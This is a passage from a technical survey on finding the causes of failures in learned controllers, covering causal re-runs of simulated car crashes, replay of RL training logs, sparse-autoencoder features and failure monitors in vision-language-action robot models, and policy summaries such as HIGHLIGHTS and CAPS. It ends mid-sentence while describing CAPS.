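The researchers tested the algorithm in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive, with each simulator's standard neural network driving the car. They used 12 track configurations in LiteRacer and 3 in MetaDrive, and collected 100 crashes for each, in scenes with 15 to 19 obstacles. The car had observed every obstacle in these scenes, and the search was not allowed to remove the one the car hit. For comparison, they also ran an exhaustive search, which tried removing each obstacle, then each pair, and so on until a removal changed the outcome.

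The guided search needed fewer simulations in all 75 combinations of track and obstacle count, but the reduction ranged from about 5% to 78%. On one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, it took 97 runs, including the 50 used for the estimate, instead of 447. On the curved MetaDrive track with 19 obstacles, it took 324 instead of 340, so the ranking saved only slightly more runs than it used.

Elimelech and colleagues found that whether a ranking is worthwhile can depend on the sample size. When they looked for sufficient explanations in scenes with 15 obstacles, exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 runs. A guided search took 399 with 200 sampling runs, but 1,261 with only 100. With 6 obstacles, exhaustive search took 64 runs, always fewer than the guided search.

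### Counterfactual scenes, DeCaF and random search

A necessary explanation identifies what to change, but engineers often want a complete scene in which the car succeeds. Such a counterfactual scene is most useful when it is close to the original. Yaacov and colleagues use the first third of their simulations to find necessary explanations. In the rest, they shift only the obstacles in those explanations and keep the closest scene that avoids the failure.

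They compared this method with DeCaF, which was developed for failing tests of simulated control systems. Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) present DeCaF in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*. It trains a model on passed and failed tests, uses the model to look for a passing input similar to the failing one, and checks that input in the simulator. In one example, a sequence of throttle and brake commands makes an engine exceed 4,750 revolutions per minute. DeCaF keeps the engine below this limit by changing the throttle during two intervals and the brake during one. It also summarises the repair as a rule about which values are safe at which times.

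The most successful version of DeCaF repaired 82% of failing tests on average across three simulated vehicle systems. Ghazal and colleagues restored the changed inputs one at a time and re-ran the tests to check whether every change was needed. This version's average necessity score was only 0.55, which means many of its repairs included changes that weren't needed to prevent the failure.

Yaacov and colleagues also tested a random search that shifted obstacles anywhere in the scene. In LiteRacer, random search and the method based on necessary explanations each found a scene without the original failure in every case, while DeCaF sometimes found none. The causal analysis therefore adds nothing in LiteRacer if any such scene will do. But with a budget of 400 simulations, the method based on necessary explanations found scenes closer to the original than random search did in every setting,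 and closer than DeCaF did in 74 of 75.

MetaDrive was harder. On its straight track, with 200 simulations per crash, necessary explanations had success rates of 75–95%, depending on the number of obstacles, compared with 35–50% for random search and 30–45% for DeCaF. The small budget may have disadvantaged DeCaF, which has to learn a model before it can search. In their own study, Ghazal and colleagues collected training data with 30 to 50 searches per requirement, each of up to 300 steps.

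### Causes that the chosen changes cannot reveal

A re-run can only identify causes that the investigators decided to vary. Elimelech and colleagues keep the shape of the track fixed, so a sharp bend never appears in an explanation, even if the car would have passed the same obstacles safely on a straight road.

The result also depends on the kind of change investigators make. Suppose they apply the method to the warehouse cart and, as in the driving experiments, keep the pallet that it hit, which leaves only the stripe to change. If they remove the stripe, the cart never brakes and hits the pallet at full speed, so the stripe has a responsibility of 0 and the search finds no necessary explanation. If they instead move the stripe 4 metres nearer, the cart brakes in time, so the stripe counts as a cause.

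*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by allowing obstacles to move. It defines an obstacle's responsibility as $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the size of the smallest change that involves the obstacle and avoids the crash. For the cart's stripe, where $d$ is 4 metres, this gives 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. In one crash they studied, removing any one of five obstacles avoided the crash, so all five had a responsibility of 1 under the old definition. Under the new definition, their scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.90, and the three highest belonged to the obstacles that could reproduce the crash by themselves.

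### When the same run gives different results

Re-running a failure to find its cause assumes that a scene leads to the same outcome every time, but in simulators it often doesn't. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that the driving simulator CARLA produced significantly different runs from identical starting conditions, especially after collisions or when the computer was under heavy load.

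The controller can also be random. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies a robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model (a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions). The model generates each action from random noise, so the arm may grasp an object in one run and miss it in the next, even in the same scene.

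Randomness can make an irrelevant factor look like a cause. Suppose a crash happens in 70% of identical runs. If an investigator removes an irrelevant obstacle and re-runs the scene once, there is a 30% chance that the crash will not happen, which would make the obstacle look necessary for the crash. Investigators can avoid this mistake by running each version of the scene repeatedly and comparing how often the failure occurs.

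Valle and colleagues used delta debugging, which cuts away part of a failing test and keeps the cut if the same kind of failure still occurs often enough. They usually repeated each version of a test 30 times. For a wheeled robot that left its circuit, they started the run closer and closer to the point of failure. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because random differences had less time to build up. However, shortening a single test with 50 repetitions could take more than 24 hours.

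Re-running a test in the same simulator can't correct an error that the simulator makes every time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) therefore runs the same test in different simulators and gives more weight to results on which they agree, although different simulators can still model real roads incorrectly in the same way.

### Replaying the training history

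Removing obstacles shows what led to a crash, but not why the controller learned to respond to them as it does. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) investigates this by replaying the training. Its driving agent stores its Q-values in a table, with one entry for each combination of state and action. Each training step corrects one entry using the Q-learning rule, and a log records every correction. Repeating the corrections in the same order produces exactly the same table, so the researchers can change one logged event and calculate its effect instead of estimating it.

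They call a logged step a bad experience if it involved a safety or task event, such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian. They can skip the step entirely, or neutralise it by keeping the step and removing only its penalty. They measure the effect on the agent's preference between two actions $A$ and $B$ in a state $s$:

$$\Delta = Q(s,A) - Q(s,B)$$

In one example, the agent brakes and steers left at a junction instead of accelerating straight ahead. In training episode 435, it had accelerated straight ahead in the same state and left the road. Replaying the log with that one step altered gives:

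| Treatment of the bad experience | Preference for braking left | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 6.14 | brake and steer left |
| Penalty removed | 0.48 | brake and steer left |
| Skipped | −1.49 | accelerate straight ahead |

The experience accounts for a total difference of 7.63. Its penalty contributes 5.66 of this, about three quarters. The remaining 1.97 comes from the step's other consequences, mainly that the episode ended there and earned no further reward.

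The researchers trained the agent in CARLA in six stages of increasing difficulty. The last was a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. They then tested three versions of the agent from 40 new starting positions. The versions differed clearly in three stages:

| Stage | All experiences kept | Bad experiences skipped | Penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
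| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are successful runs out of 40. In the other three stages, the versions differed by at most two runs. In two of the stages, removing only the penalties hurt performance more than skipping the experiences did, probably because the agent still learned from the dangerous actions but the feedback now reflected only the progress they brought.

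Part of the fall from 33 to 0 may come from altering so much of the log. Bad experiences made up about 22% of the log for the full task, and the researchers did not test removing the same number of ordinary experiences. Each stage also had only one training run, which makes the result less conclusive.

### Tracing single decisions

For a finer test, Irfan and colleagues examined runs where the trained agent succeeded and an altered version failed. They picked a decision shortly before each failure where the two would act differently, which gave 47 distinct decisions. They then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that accounted for each difference. For 46 of them, skipping or neutralising such a group made the trained agent choose the failing version's action. The median group contained one experience.

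Removing the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere never changed the decision. This is weak evidence, because most entries in a table have little effect on each other. A stricter control, removing ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same state, changed the decision in 6 of 26 cases, so bad experiences are not always the only basis for a choice. Many of the agent's choices in the full task were also close to ties, so a small edit could reverse them.

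The researchers also checked whether these decisions mattered for driving. They let a failing version drive up to the decision and then gave control to the trained agent. The agent reached the goal in 3 of 9 valid runs, and in none after they removed the experiences behind the decision. In the other six runs, the car was one to four steps from leaving the road, and even the fully trained agent could not keep it on the road. These situations were also unusual for the trained agent, which had passed through the state in only 38 of its 140 corresponding successful runs.

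Replaying a fixed log differs from training again, because an agent that had never left the road in episode 435 might have explored different places afterwards and produced a different log. More importantly for diagnosis, D'BEAST can trace a decision only to events that happened, so it can't explain a failure like the cart's, which came from missing data.

### Estimating influence in neural networks

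Most learned controllers use a neural network instead of a table, so each training step can affect the controller's behaviour in every state. Finding the exact effect of one experience would require retraining the network without it. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method that makes each experience's influence easier to estimate, without this retraining. Removing the influence of harmful experiences significantly improved agents that had been performing poorly.

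*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the direction in which a training record pushed the network's parameters with the direction that would make a given action more likely. If the directions match, the record encouraged the action. The most harmful records typically contained a wrong estimate of how good an action was, for example when an agent moved away from its goal and the training algorithm rated the move as better than average. The method covers only the latest round of training.

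*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation over several rounds. This matters because, in a spacecraft-landing task, some records that looked harmful in the short term turned out to be helpful later. To test their estimates, the researchers removed groups of records and trained again. The rank correlation between predicted and real effects was about 0.19 for one simulated robot and 0.22 for another, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. A simpler method scored 0.06 and 0.14. The new estimates are better, but still a poor basis for blaming a particular failure on a particular record.

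*CUPID* (2025) points out that low imitation error does not guarantee success for robots that learn from demonstrations, and that once such a robot runs by itself, there are no labels giving the correct action at each step.

### From the scene to the software

Re-running a scene can show that a car stops because of a truck, but not what happens inside the controller between the camera and the brakes. In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) go further for driving systems built from separate modules. In one of their cases, a car stopped unexpectedly in a roundabout. When they removed a red truck from the simulation, the car drove on, so the truck had triggered the stop.

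They then put the truck back and varied the software's settings. One network in the system estimates the probability that the car should brake. The truck looked somewhat like a red traffic light, which raised the estimate to about 0.2, above the emergency braking threshold of 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop, but raising the speed limit did not. This locates the fault much more precisely than identifying the truck alone, although replaying one accident can't show whether the higher threshold would make the car ignore real red lights.

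The second step works because the system has a named threshold that engineers can change. A controller that is a single network turning camera images into steering commands has no such threshold, so investigators have to work with the network's internal activity.

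## Measuring and altering the network's internal activity

A network's internal activity consists of the numbers that each layer passes to the next while the controller chooses an action. Researchers can record these numbers and check whether they track something recognisable, such as the distance to an obstacle. They can also overwrite the numbers during a run and watch what the machine does. Overwriting them in the warehouse cart showed that its braking did not depend on the network's estimate of the pallet's distance, even though that estimate was accurate.

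### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The simplest way to read internal activity is with a *linear probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a fact from recorded activity. For activity $g$, it calculates one score for each possible answer $k$,

$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

and picks the answer with the highest score. A probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it can do little calculation of its own. If it predicts a fact well, the network has probably done most of the work already.

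*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to test whether a game-playing network plans ahead. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has no built-in model of the game or search procedure. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move.

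For each square, the probes predicted the side from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They could also predict that either event would never happen. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given the board itself, which suggests that the network had calculated these future events.

The predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. In some puzzles the first route was not feasible, and a longer one replaced it before the agent reached it. Making the agent wait five steps before its first move gave it extra rounds of calculation, which made the predicted routes more accurate.

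Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent acts on these routes. In one set of 200 puzzles, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activity of squares on the short path, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the puzzle by the long path in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer. Random vectors of similar size had the same effect in 28–34% of cases. For routes along which the agent pushes a box, the probe's vectors worked in 56–81% of cases and random vectors in 4–32%. The agent therefore acts on its plan, at least in this game, and an investigator could in principle spot a harmful route before the agent takes the first step.

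### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to choose in advance what a probe should look for. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because researchers can then check the probe's result against a known answer. But an investigator who doesn't know the cause of a failure may not know what to probe for. With other methods, researchers start from the network's activity and interpret it afterwards.

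In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) altered the activity of individual neurons. Vision-language-action models start out as models of images and text, and some of their neurons still make particular words more likely, even though the finished model outputs only robot actions. The researchers grouped neurons associated with words such as "fast", "slow" and "up", then *steered* the model by holding a group at a fixed value while a simulated arm worked. The arm moved about 28% farther on average with the "fast" group than with the "slow" group.

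Many neurons have no single meaning, however. A network seems to represent more quantities than a layer has neurons, so each neuron carries parts of several quantities and each quantity is spread over several neurons. This is called *superposition*. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo the mixing. It is a second network that rewrites a vector of activity $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Ahmed and colleagues use, each direction belongs to a *feature*, and the autoencoder first calculates how active feature $i$ is:

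$$\alpha_i(x) = \gamma_i \max\left(0,\; v_i^{\top} x + b_i\right)$$

The vector $v_i$ and the number $b_i$ determine when the feature comes on, and $\gamma_i$ sets its scale. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activity from a constant vector $c$ and the features' directions $u_i$, each of length 1:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(x)\,u_i$$

Training adjusts all these parts to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(x)$$

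The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity and the second penalises active features, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer active. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to 0.

Suppose a layer of the cart's network has only two neurons, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for high speed, (0, 1) for a near stripe and (0.6, 0.8) for a near pallet. The activity (1.2, 1.6) could be 1.2 of "high speed" plus 1.6 of "near stripe", or 2 of "near pallet" alone. Both rebuild the activity exactly, but the penalty is $2.8\lambda$ for the pair and $2\lambda$ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. Neither neuron alone would have revealed the pallet. However, the preference for few features is an assumption about how networks store information, and if the cart was in fact moving fast near a stripe, the autoencoder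 would wrongly indicate a pallet.

### Naming features and testing the names

Ahmed and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder in a system called MIND, which detects failures of robot arms and tries to explain them. They tested it on three VLAs: OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA. Many of the tests used LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks such as putting a black bowl on a plate.

The researchers first record activity from a layer near the middle of the network, keeping a separate vector for each *token*, which is one patch of the camera image, one word of the instruction or one part of the upcoming action. For OpenVLA, they fit a dictionary of 16,384 features, of which about fifty are active at a time. On one group of tasks, activity rebuilt from these features misses about 20% of the variation in the original, so the features don't capture everything the network computes.

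They also write a list of possible names before examining any feature. *State concepts* describe the situation, such as "gripper near the bowl". *Decision concepts* describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator records which concepts are true in each frame, and two numbers measure how well a concept fits a feature:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{times the feature is active and the concept is true}}{\text{times the feature is active}}$$

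$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{times the feature is active and the concept is true}}{\text{times the concept is true}}$$

A concept can become a feature's name if the precision is at least 0.9, the recall is at least 0.05 and the feature has been active at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall is chosen. Suppose a feature is active 200 times, the gripper is about to close in 190 of those cases, and it is about to close 1,000 times in total. The precision is 190/200 = 0.95 and the recall is 190/1,000 = 0.19, so "gripper closing next" qualifies.

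The name must then meet the same limits on new runs. The feature has to be active in at least five of them, and no single run can supply more than half of the cases. On OpenVLA, 15 to 31 features for decisions and 13 to 28 for states kept their names when runs began from new starting positions, depending on the group of tasks. Under the same rule, no individual neurons, random directions or features of an untrained copy of the network received valid names.

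A feature's name describes what is true when the feature is active, but the feature may not influence the arm. To test this for decision concepts, the researchers *clamp* the feature, holding it at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the simulated robot runs. For 12 of 14 motion concepts on OpenVLA, clamping raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Clamping other features, or pushing the activity in a random direction, raised the share by no more than 0.08. The other two concepts were both downward movements, for which the share rose from about 0.35 to 0.68 in one group of tasks and 0.54 in another.

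On π0.5, clamping moved the arm the wrong way. Clamping the feature named for movement along +x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06, while clamping random features gave 0.48. A feature associated with −x, whose precision was too low for it to be named for that direction, increased the share to 1. Probes trained with labels also pointed the wrong way, so Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions rather than to the naming rule. In such a model, strengthening a feature called "move away from the person" could send the arm toward the person.

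The experiments did not apply this test to state concepts. The label "gripper near the bowl" is therefore based only on correlation, and the experiments do not show whether the network uses that feature to choose its actions.

### The dispute over memorised features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) concluded that most features respond only to particular training runs, which makes them of little use for diagnosis. They call a feature *general* if it responds to the same kind of event in many different runs, and *memorised* if it stays active through much of one run or a few very similar ones. A network that relies on memorised features may be replaying demonstrations, which would make it likely to fail when the scene changes.

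The researchers labelled 30 features by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The classifier uses the share of runs in which each feature is active, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strong it gets.

| Model and training data | Features | Classed as memorised |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, one group of LIBERO tasks | 9,389 | 99.6% |

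DROID is a larger and more varied collection of robot demonstrations, and the model trained on it has more general features. Swann and colleagues consider such comparisons more informative than the percentages. The classifier has only two categories, and it labels some features that look general as memorised because they respond to rare events. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) adds three measurements and uses a classifier with more than two categories.

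The general features can strongly affect the robot's behaviour. One is active when the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. When Swann and colleagues strengthened it, the simulated robot went to the object and hovered there without picking it up. Strengthening another, which is normally active while the robot carries something, made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. In one run, the robot pushed a basket out of the way. However, many features with equally clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects.

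Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorised features results from the method. Swann's team averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector, and a person named each feature after viewing the runs in which it was active. MIND keeps the tokens separate and tests names on new runs. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also moves away from naming by inspection, by tying features to events in the recorded runs.

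The two sets of results conflict less than this argument suggests. On OpenVLA, at most 59 of MIND's 16,384 features (under 0.4%) kept a name when the robot started from new positions, and Swann and colleagues classed about 0.4% of their OpenVLA features as general. MIND found far more on π0.5, where 4,425 features received names, but that model ran only one task from each of four groups, so the researchers tested the names on new layouts and not on new tasks. A feature without a name isn't necessarily memorised, since it may track something missing from the list of concepts. Both studies found evidence of general features that influence the robot, but the share of memorised features depends heavily on how researchers separate them from general ones.

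Grant, Zhao and Wang made a wider comparison in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, covering more than 25,000 runs of three robot models, and found that vision dominates language in them. If a robot fetches the wrong object, an investigator should therefore consider whether the written instruction influenced its actions at all.

### An alarm that can be split into concepts

MIND uses its named features to raise an alarm while the robot is working. For each feature, it keeps five numbers: whether the feature is active now, the share of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was active, and how often it has recently switched on or off. These numbers form a long list $z_t$, and the alarm's score is a weighted sum:

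$$s_t = w^{\top} z_t + w_0$$

Training chooses the weights to separate frames of successful runs from frames of failed runs. It excludes frames from before the failure begins, because the robot may still have been acting correctly. The alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. The researchers set this threshold so that about 5% of successful training runs raise a false alarm.

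A weighted sum can be divided exactly into the contributions of its parts:

$$s_t - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j} - \bar{z}_j)$$

The bars mark averages over successful frames. Adding up the terms for all features with the same name gives that concept's share of the alarm score. If "gripper closing next" has a weight of 2 and was active in 60% of recent frames instead of the usual 10%, it adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the score. The score also rises when a feature with a negative weight is less active than usual. If "bowl grasped" has a weight of −3 and was active in none of the recent frames instead of the usual 40%, it adds −3 × −0.4 = 1.2.

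In the example of the gripper that closes short of the bowl, the feature for "gripper closing next" becomes active while the one for "gripper near the bowl" is still off, and "bowl grasped" never becomes active. MIND classifies this as a decision to close too early. If the network had wrongly represented the bowl as within reach, "gripper near the bowl" should also have been active.

The weak point in this reasoning is that it relies on a feature being inactive. A feature can be labelled with a concept even if its recall is only 0.05. Such a feature is off 95% of the time when the gripper is near the bowl, so its inactivity is very weak evidence that the gripper is elsewhere. On a physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues found that linear probes could read every concept from the network, including concepts for which the dictionary had no valid feature. The network may therefore represent something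 that MIND's features do not show.

The contributions can also be hard to interpret. In one run with the black bowl, the alarm sounded 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30% of the evidence and a forward movement for 13%. Another 32% came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, which indicates that something was unusual but not what it was.

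### Good alarms and poor diagnoses

Ahmed and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the chance that an alarm scores a random failure higher than a random success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect alarm gives 1. In simulation, a monitor using π0.5's named features reached 0.991 and one using the raw activity reached 0.988, a difference well within the uncertainty. The named-feature monitor caught 99% of failures, compared with 95% for the raw-activity monitor, and its typical alarm came 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25. It raised false alarms on 3 of the 88 successful runs (3%), compared with 5 (6%) for the raw-activity monitor.

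These figures show that naming the features did not make detection worse, but they do not show that the explanations were correct. The π0.5 monitor used decision trees instead of a weighted sum to combine its features, so the exact split above does not apply to its score.

To test the explanations, the researchers had a language model turn MIND's record of each failure into a short note and compared the type of failure it named with the simulator's. They also tried a simple mechanical rule on the same record. On OpenVLA, the results were:

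| Group of tasks | AUROC of the alarm | Failure type right in the note | Failure type right by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1.00 | 2 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| Object | 0.89 | 9 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Goal | 0.92 | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

The notes were right in 15 of 48 cases and the rule in 16. The alarm separated failures from successes perfectly in the Spatial tasks, where the diagnosis was worst. A detector can use any difference between good and bad runs, while a diagnosis has to identify the one that matters. Ahmed and colleagues blame the list of concepts, which omits some stages that distinguish one type of failure from another. The language model was not the main obstacle, since 85–89% of its answers about the grasp and movement agreed with MIND's record.

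Results on a physical arm running π0.5 were weak even for detection. The AUROC was 0.70 for placing a pot and its lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups, and neither result was clearly better than guessing. The monitor that used raw activity did about as well, at 0.74 and 0.61. An operator ended failed attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, so only 9–14% of the frames in those attempts showed the failure, compared with about 65% in the OpenVLA simulations. The best of several variants reached 0.84 on the stove task and detected 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm in eight successful attempts. The failure described in its notes was correct in at most 3 of the 8 stove cases that the researchers could score.

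### Detectors that give only a score

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to turn a VLA's final-layer activity into a single failure score, using successful and failed runs from several tasks. It does not try to diagnose the failures. In a plot of one model's activity, failing runs from different tasks ended up in the same region, which the paper calls the "failure zone". In one run, the activity entered this zone when the robot dropped a pot.

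To set the alarm threshold $\delta_t$, SAFE uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that derives limits from past cases. It looks at the scores of successful runs and chooses a threshold for each moment so that a new successful run satisfies

$$\Pr\left[\,s_t < \delta_t \text{ for every } t\,\right] \ge 1-\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, at most 10% of successful runs should cause a false alarm, if they resemble the earlier ones. Averaged over four simulated test settings, the best version of SAFE had an AUROC of 0.78 on tasks it had not trained on, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each decision, so it is practical on a working robot.

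The proviso about resemblance matters because a robot is most likely to fail when conditions have changed. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added distracting objects to scenes and reworded the instructions, then re-ran the robot and used these runs to train and calibrate the detector. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that trigger an alarm. For the model π0 on a physical robot, their changes increased SAFE's F1 from 0.41 to 0.54, averaged over nine alarm settings. Predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73, since failures were common. For a related model, π0-FAST, the detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for predicting failure every time.

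SAFE's training labels are also a problem because they mark a whole run as a success or a failure, so the good start of a failed run counts as failure. *FailureSpot* (2026) shows examples in which SAFE places the start of the failure too early or too late as a result, and it trains its own detector with labels for individual moments. Locating the failure in time brings an alarm closer to diagnosis, because an investigator at least knows which part of the recording to examine.

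Detectors that learn from failed runs also need somebody to collect them, which can be expensive or dangerous. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid this with two signals that need no examples of failure. One measures how unusual the final-layer activity $f$ is compared with the training data:

$$(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average training activity and $\Sigma$ describes how it varies, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where the training activity varied little. The other signal comes from comparing successive predictions. A VLA usually predicts a series of actions, carries out the first few and then predicts again, so consecutive predictions overlap. If the overlapping parts keep differing on where the arm should go, the robot is probably in trouble.

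The better signal varied by task. On a cup task with one VLA, comparing plans gave an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.97 (1 is perfect), while detecting unusual activity gave 0.78. On a drawer task, comparing plans gave 0.83 and detecting unusual activity gave 0.90. Combining the two signals worked well on nearly all tasks. Which signal triggered the alarm may offer a rough clue to the fault, since a robot can move smoothly in an unfamiliar situation or keep changing course in a familiar one.

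Internal activity may not be the best source for an alarm. *ActProbe* (2026) reads only the robot's actions, so it works even when the manufacturer gives no access to the network. It argues that internal features mix the appearance of the scene with the robot's behaviour, which makes it hard for a small detector to transfer to new tasks. *VLA-Scope* (2026) combines actions with internal activity in a linear model, so it can calculate how much each contributed to a prediction. But it compresses the internal activity into a summary without named concepts. An engineer can therefore learn that the activity was suspicious but not what it represented.

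### Warnings before the point of no return

A warning of failure is most useful while the robot can still recover. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) examined whether OpenVLA's internal activity contains such a warning. They recorded 500 simulated runs of ten long household tasks, and about half the runs succeeded. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the outcome from activity in the last 40 steps. Over all moments in new runs, the AUROC was 0.81 for sparse features and 0.80 for raw activity.

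To find which warnings were early enough, the researchers restored saved moments from failed runs and let the robot continue four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. They defined the *point of no return* as the first tested moment from which all later attempts failed. Before that point, the AUROC was only 0.71 for the sparse features and 0.65 for the raw activity. The uncertainty ranges of these two values overlapped widely because only 25 failures were suitable for this comparison.

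The choice of alarm threshold involved a difficult trade-off:

| Predicted failure probability needed for an alarm | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Typical warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

To catch nearly nine in ten failures in time, an operator has to accept interruptions in most successful runs. The point of no return is also specific to OpenVLA, so a person or a better controller might still rescue the robot after that point.

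Some of the early signal may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than an approaching mistake. Success rates ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for putting a book in a caddy. Ranking the 500 runs only by their task's failure rate would score about 0.70, close to the 0.71 above and to the 0.68 that the classifiers achieved in the first 80 steps. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same task would separate the two effects.

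Rogers and colleagues also looked for individual features linked to the outcome. Of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed. In the moka pot task, its activity rose when the gripper reached a pot and stalled without lifting it. In another task, it was active while the robot held a mug near an open microwave, so its meaning depends on the task. The researchers had a vision-language model describe such patterns, then tested whether the descriptions could predict the features' activity in new clips. The descriptions scored 0.76 on average, compared with 0.58 for descriptions taken from other features.

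Rogers and colleagues regard these features as markers of success or failure, not causes. Feature 480 might contribute to the stall, or it might only reflect that the arm has stopped. Holding it at zero and checking whether the robot then lifts the pot would help distinguish the two.

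## Summarising behaviour from recorded episodes

A controller's behaviour is easier to record than its internal activity, but nobody can watch thousands of episodes, and most of the footage would show nothing of interest. Researchers therefore condense the recordings into global explanations, such as a few short clips or a map of the controller's typical behaviour. They also use the recordings to train models that predict what will happen next.

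### Clips of important moments

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, presented an algorithm that chooses clips by how much depends on the controller's next action. It scores each state by the gap between the best and the worst Q-value:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Choosing between two streets that take the same time scores low, while deciding whether to leave a motorway scores higher because missing the exit causes a long delay.

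HIGHLIGHTS runs the controller in a simulator and keeps a fixed number of clips. When the controller reaches a state with a higher importance score than the lowest-scoring clip, the algorithm replaces that clip with one showing the new state. In tests on a version of Pac-Man, Amir and Amir simulated 50 games and kept five clips of 40 states each, including ten states after the important one. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, which prevents the summary from filling with versions of the same scene.

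For a controller that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the importance score equals the weight that VIPER uses when it copies a network into a tree. The warehouse cart therefore scores 8, 9 and 109 at 16, 12 and 8 metres from the stripe, and the clips show it starting to brake at 8 metres. A run with a misplaced pallet also scores 109, because the pallet doesn't affect the network's estimates. Once clips from ordinary runs have filled the summary, a clip of the accident can't replace any of them, because only a strictly higher score displaces an existing clip.

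Amir and Amir recognise this dependence on the controller's own estimates. A poor agent may not recognise states that people would consider important, so they suggest combining the scores of several agents. The formula also works badly when many actions are possible, because the worst action may be one the agent would never consider. *I Don't Think So* (2021) adds that two agents of very different ability can produce similar summaries if they act alike in the important states. The paper compares agents by the situations in which they disagree.

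### CAPS: a graph of abstract states

Clips don't show how often something happens or what usually follows. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) addressed this by drawing a policy as a graph. Each node is an *abstract state*, a group of similar states treated as one, and each arrow is labelled with the probability of moving from one abstract state to another.

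CAPS, which McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) developed, builds such a graph and labels it in English:

1. Record at most 500 time steps of the controller's behaviour. For each step, store the state, the action, the next state, the state's estimated value and how undecided the policy was between actions.
2. Scatter artificial data points evenly among the real ones and train a decision tree to tell them apart. The regions that the tree marks as full of real points become the clusters.
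3. Choose how many clusters to keep. Cutting the tree higher up merges them into fewer, larger ones.
4. Calculate the probability of moving from each cluster to each other one.
5. Label every cluster with descriptions that the user has supplied.

In step 3, the program picks the tree height with the lowest total of three penalties:

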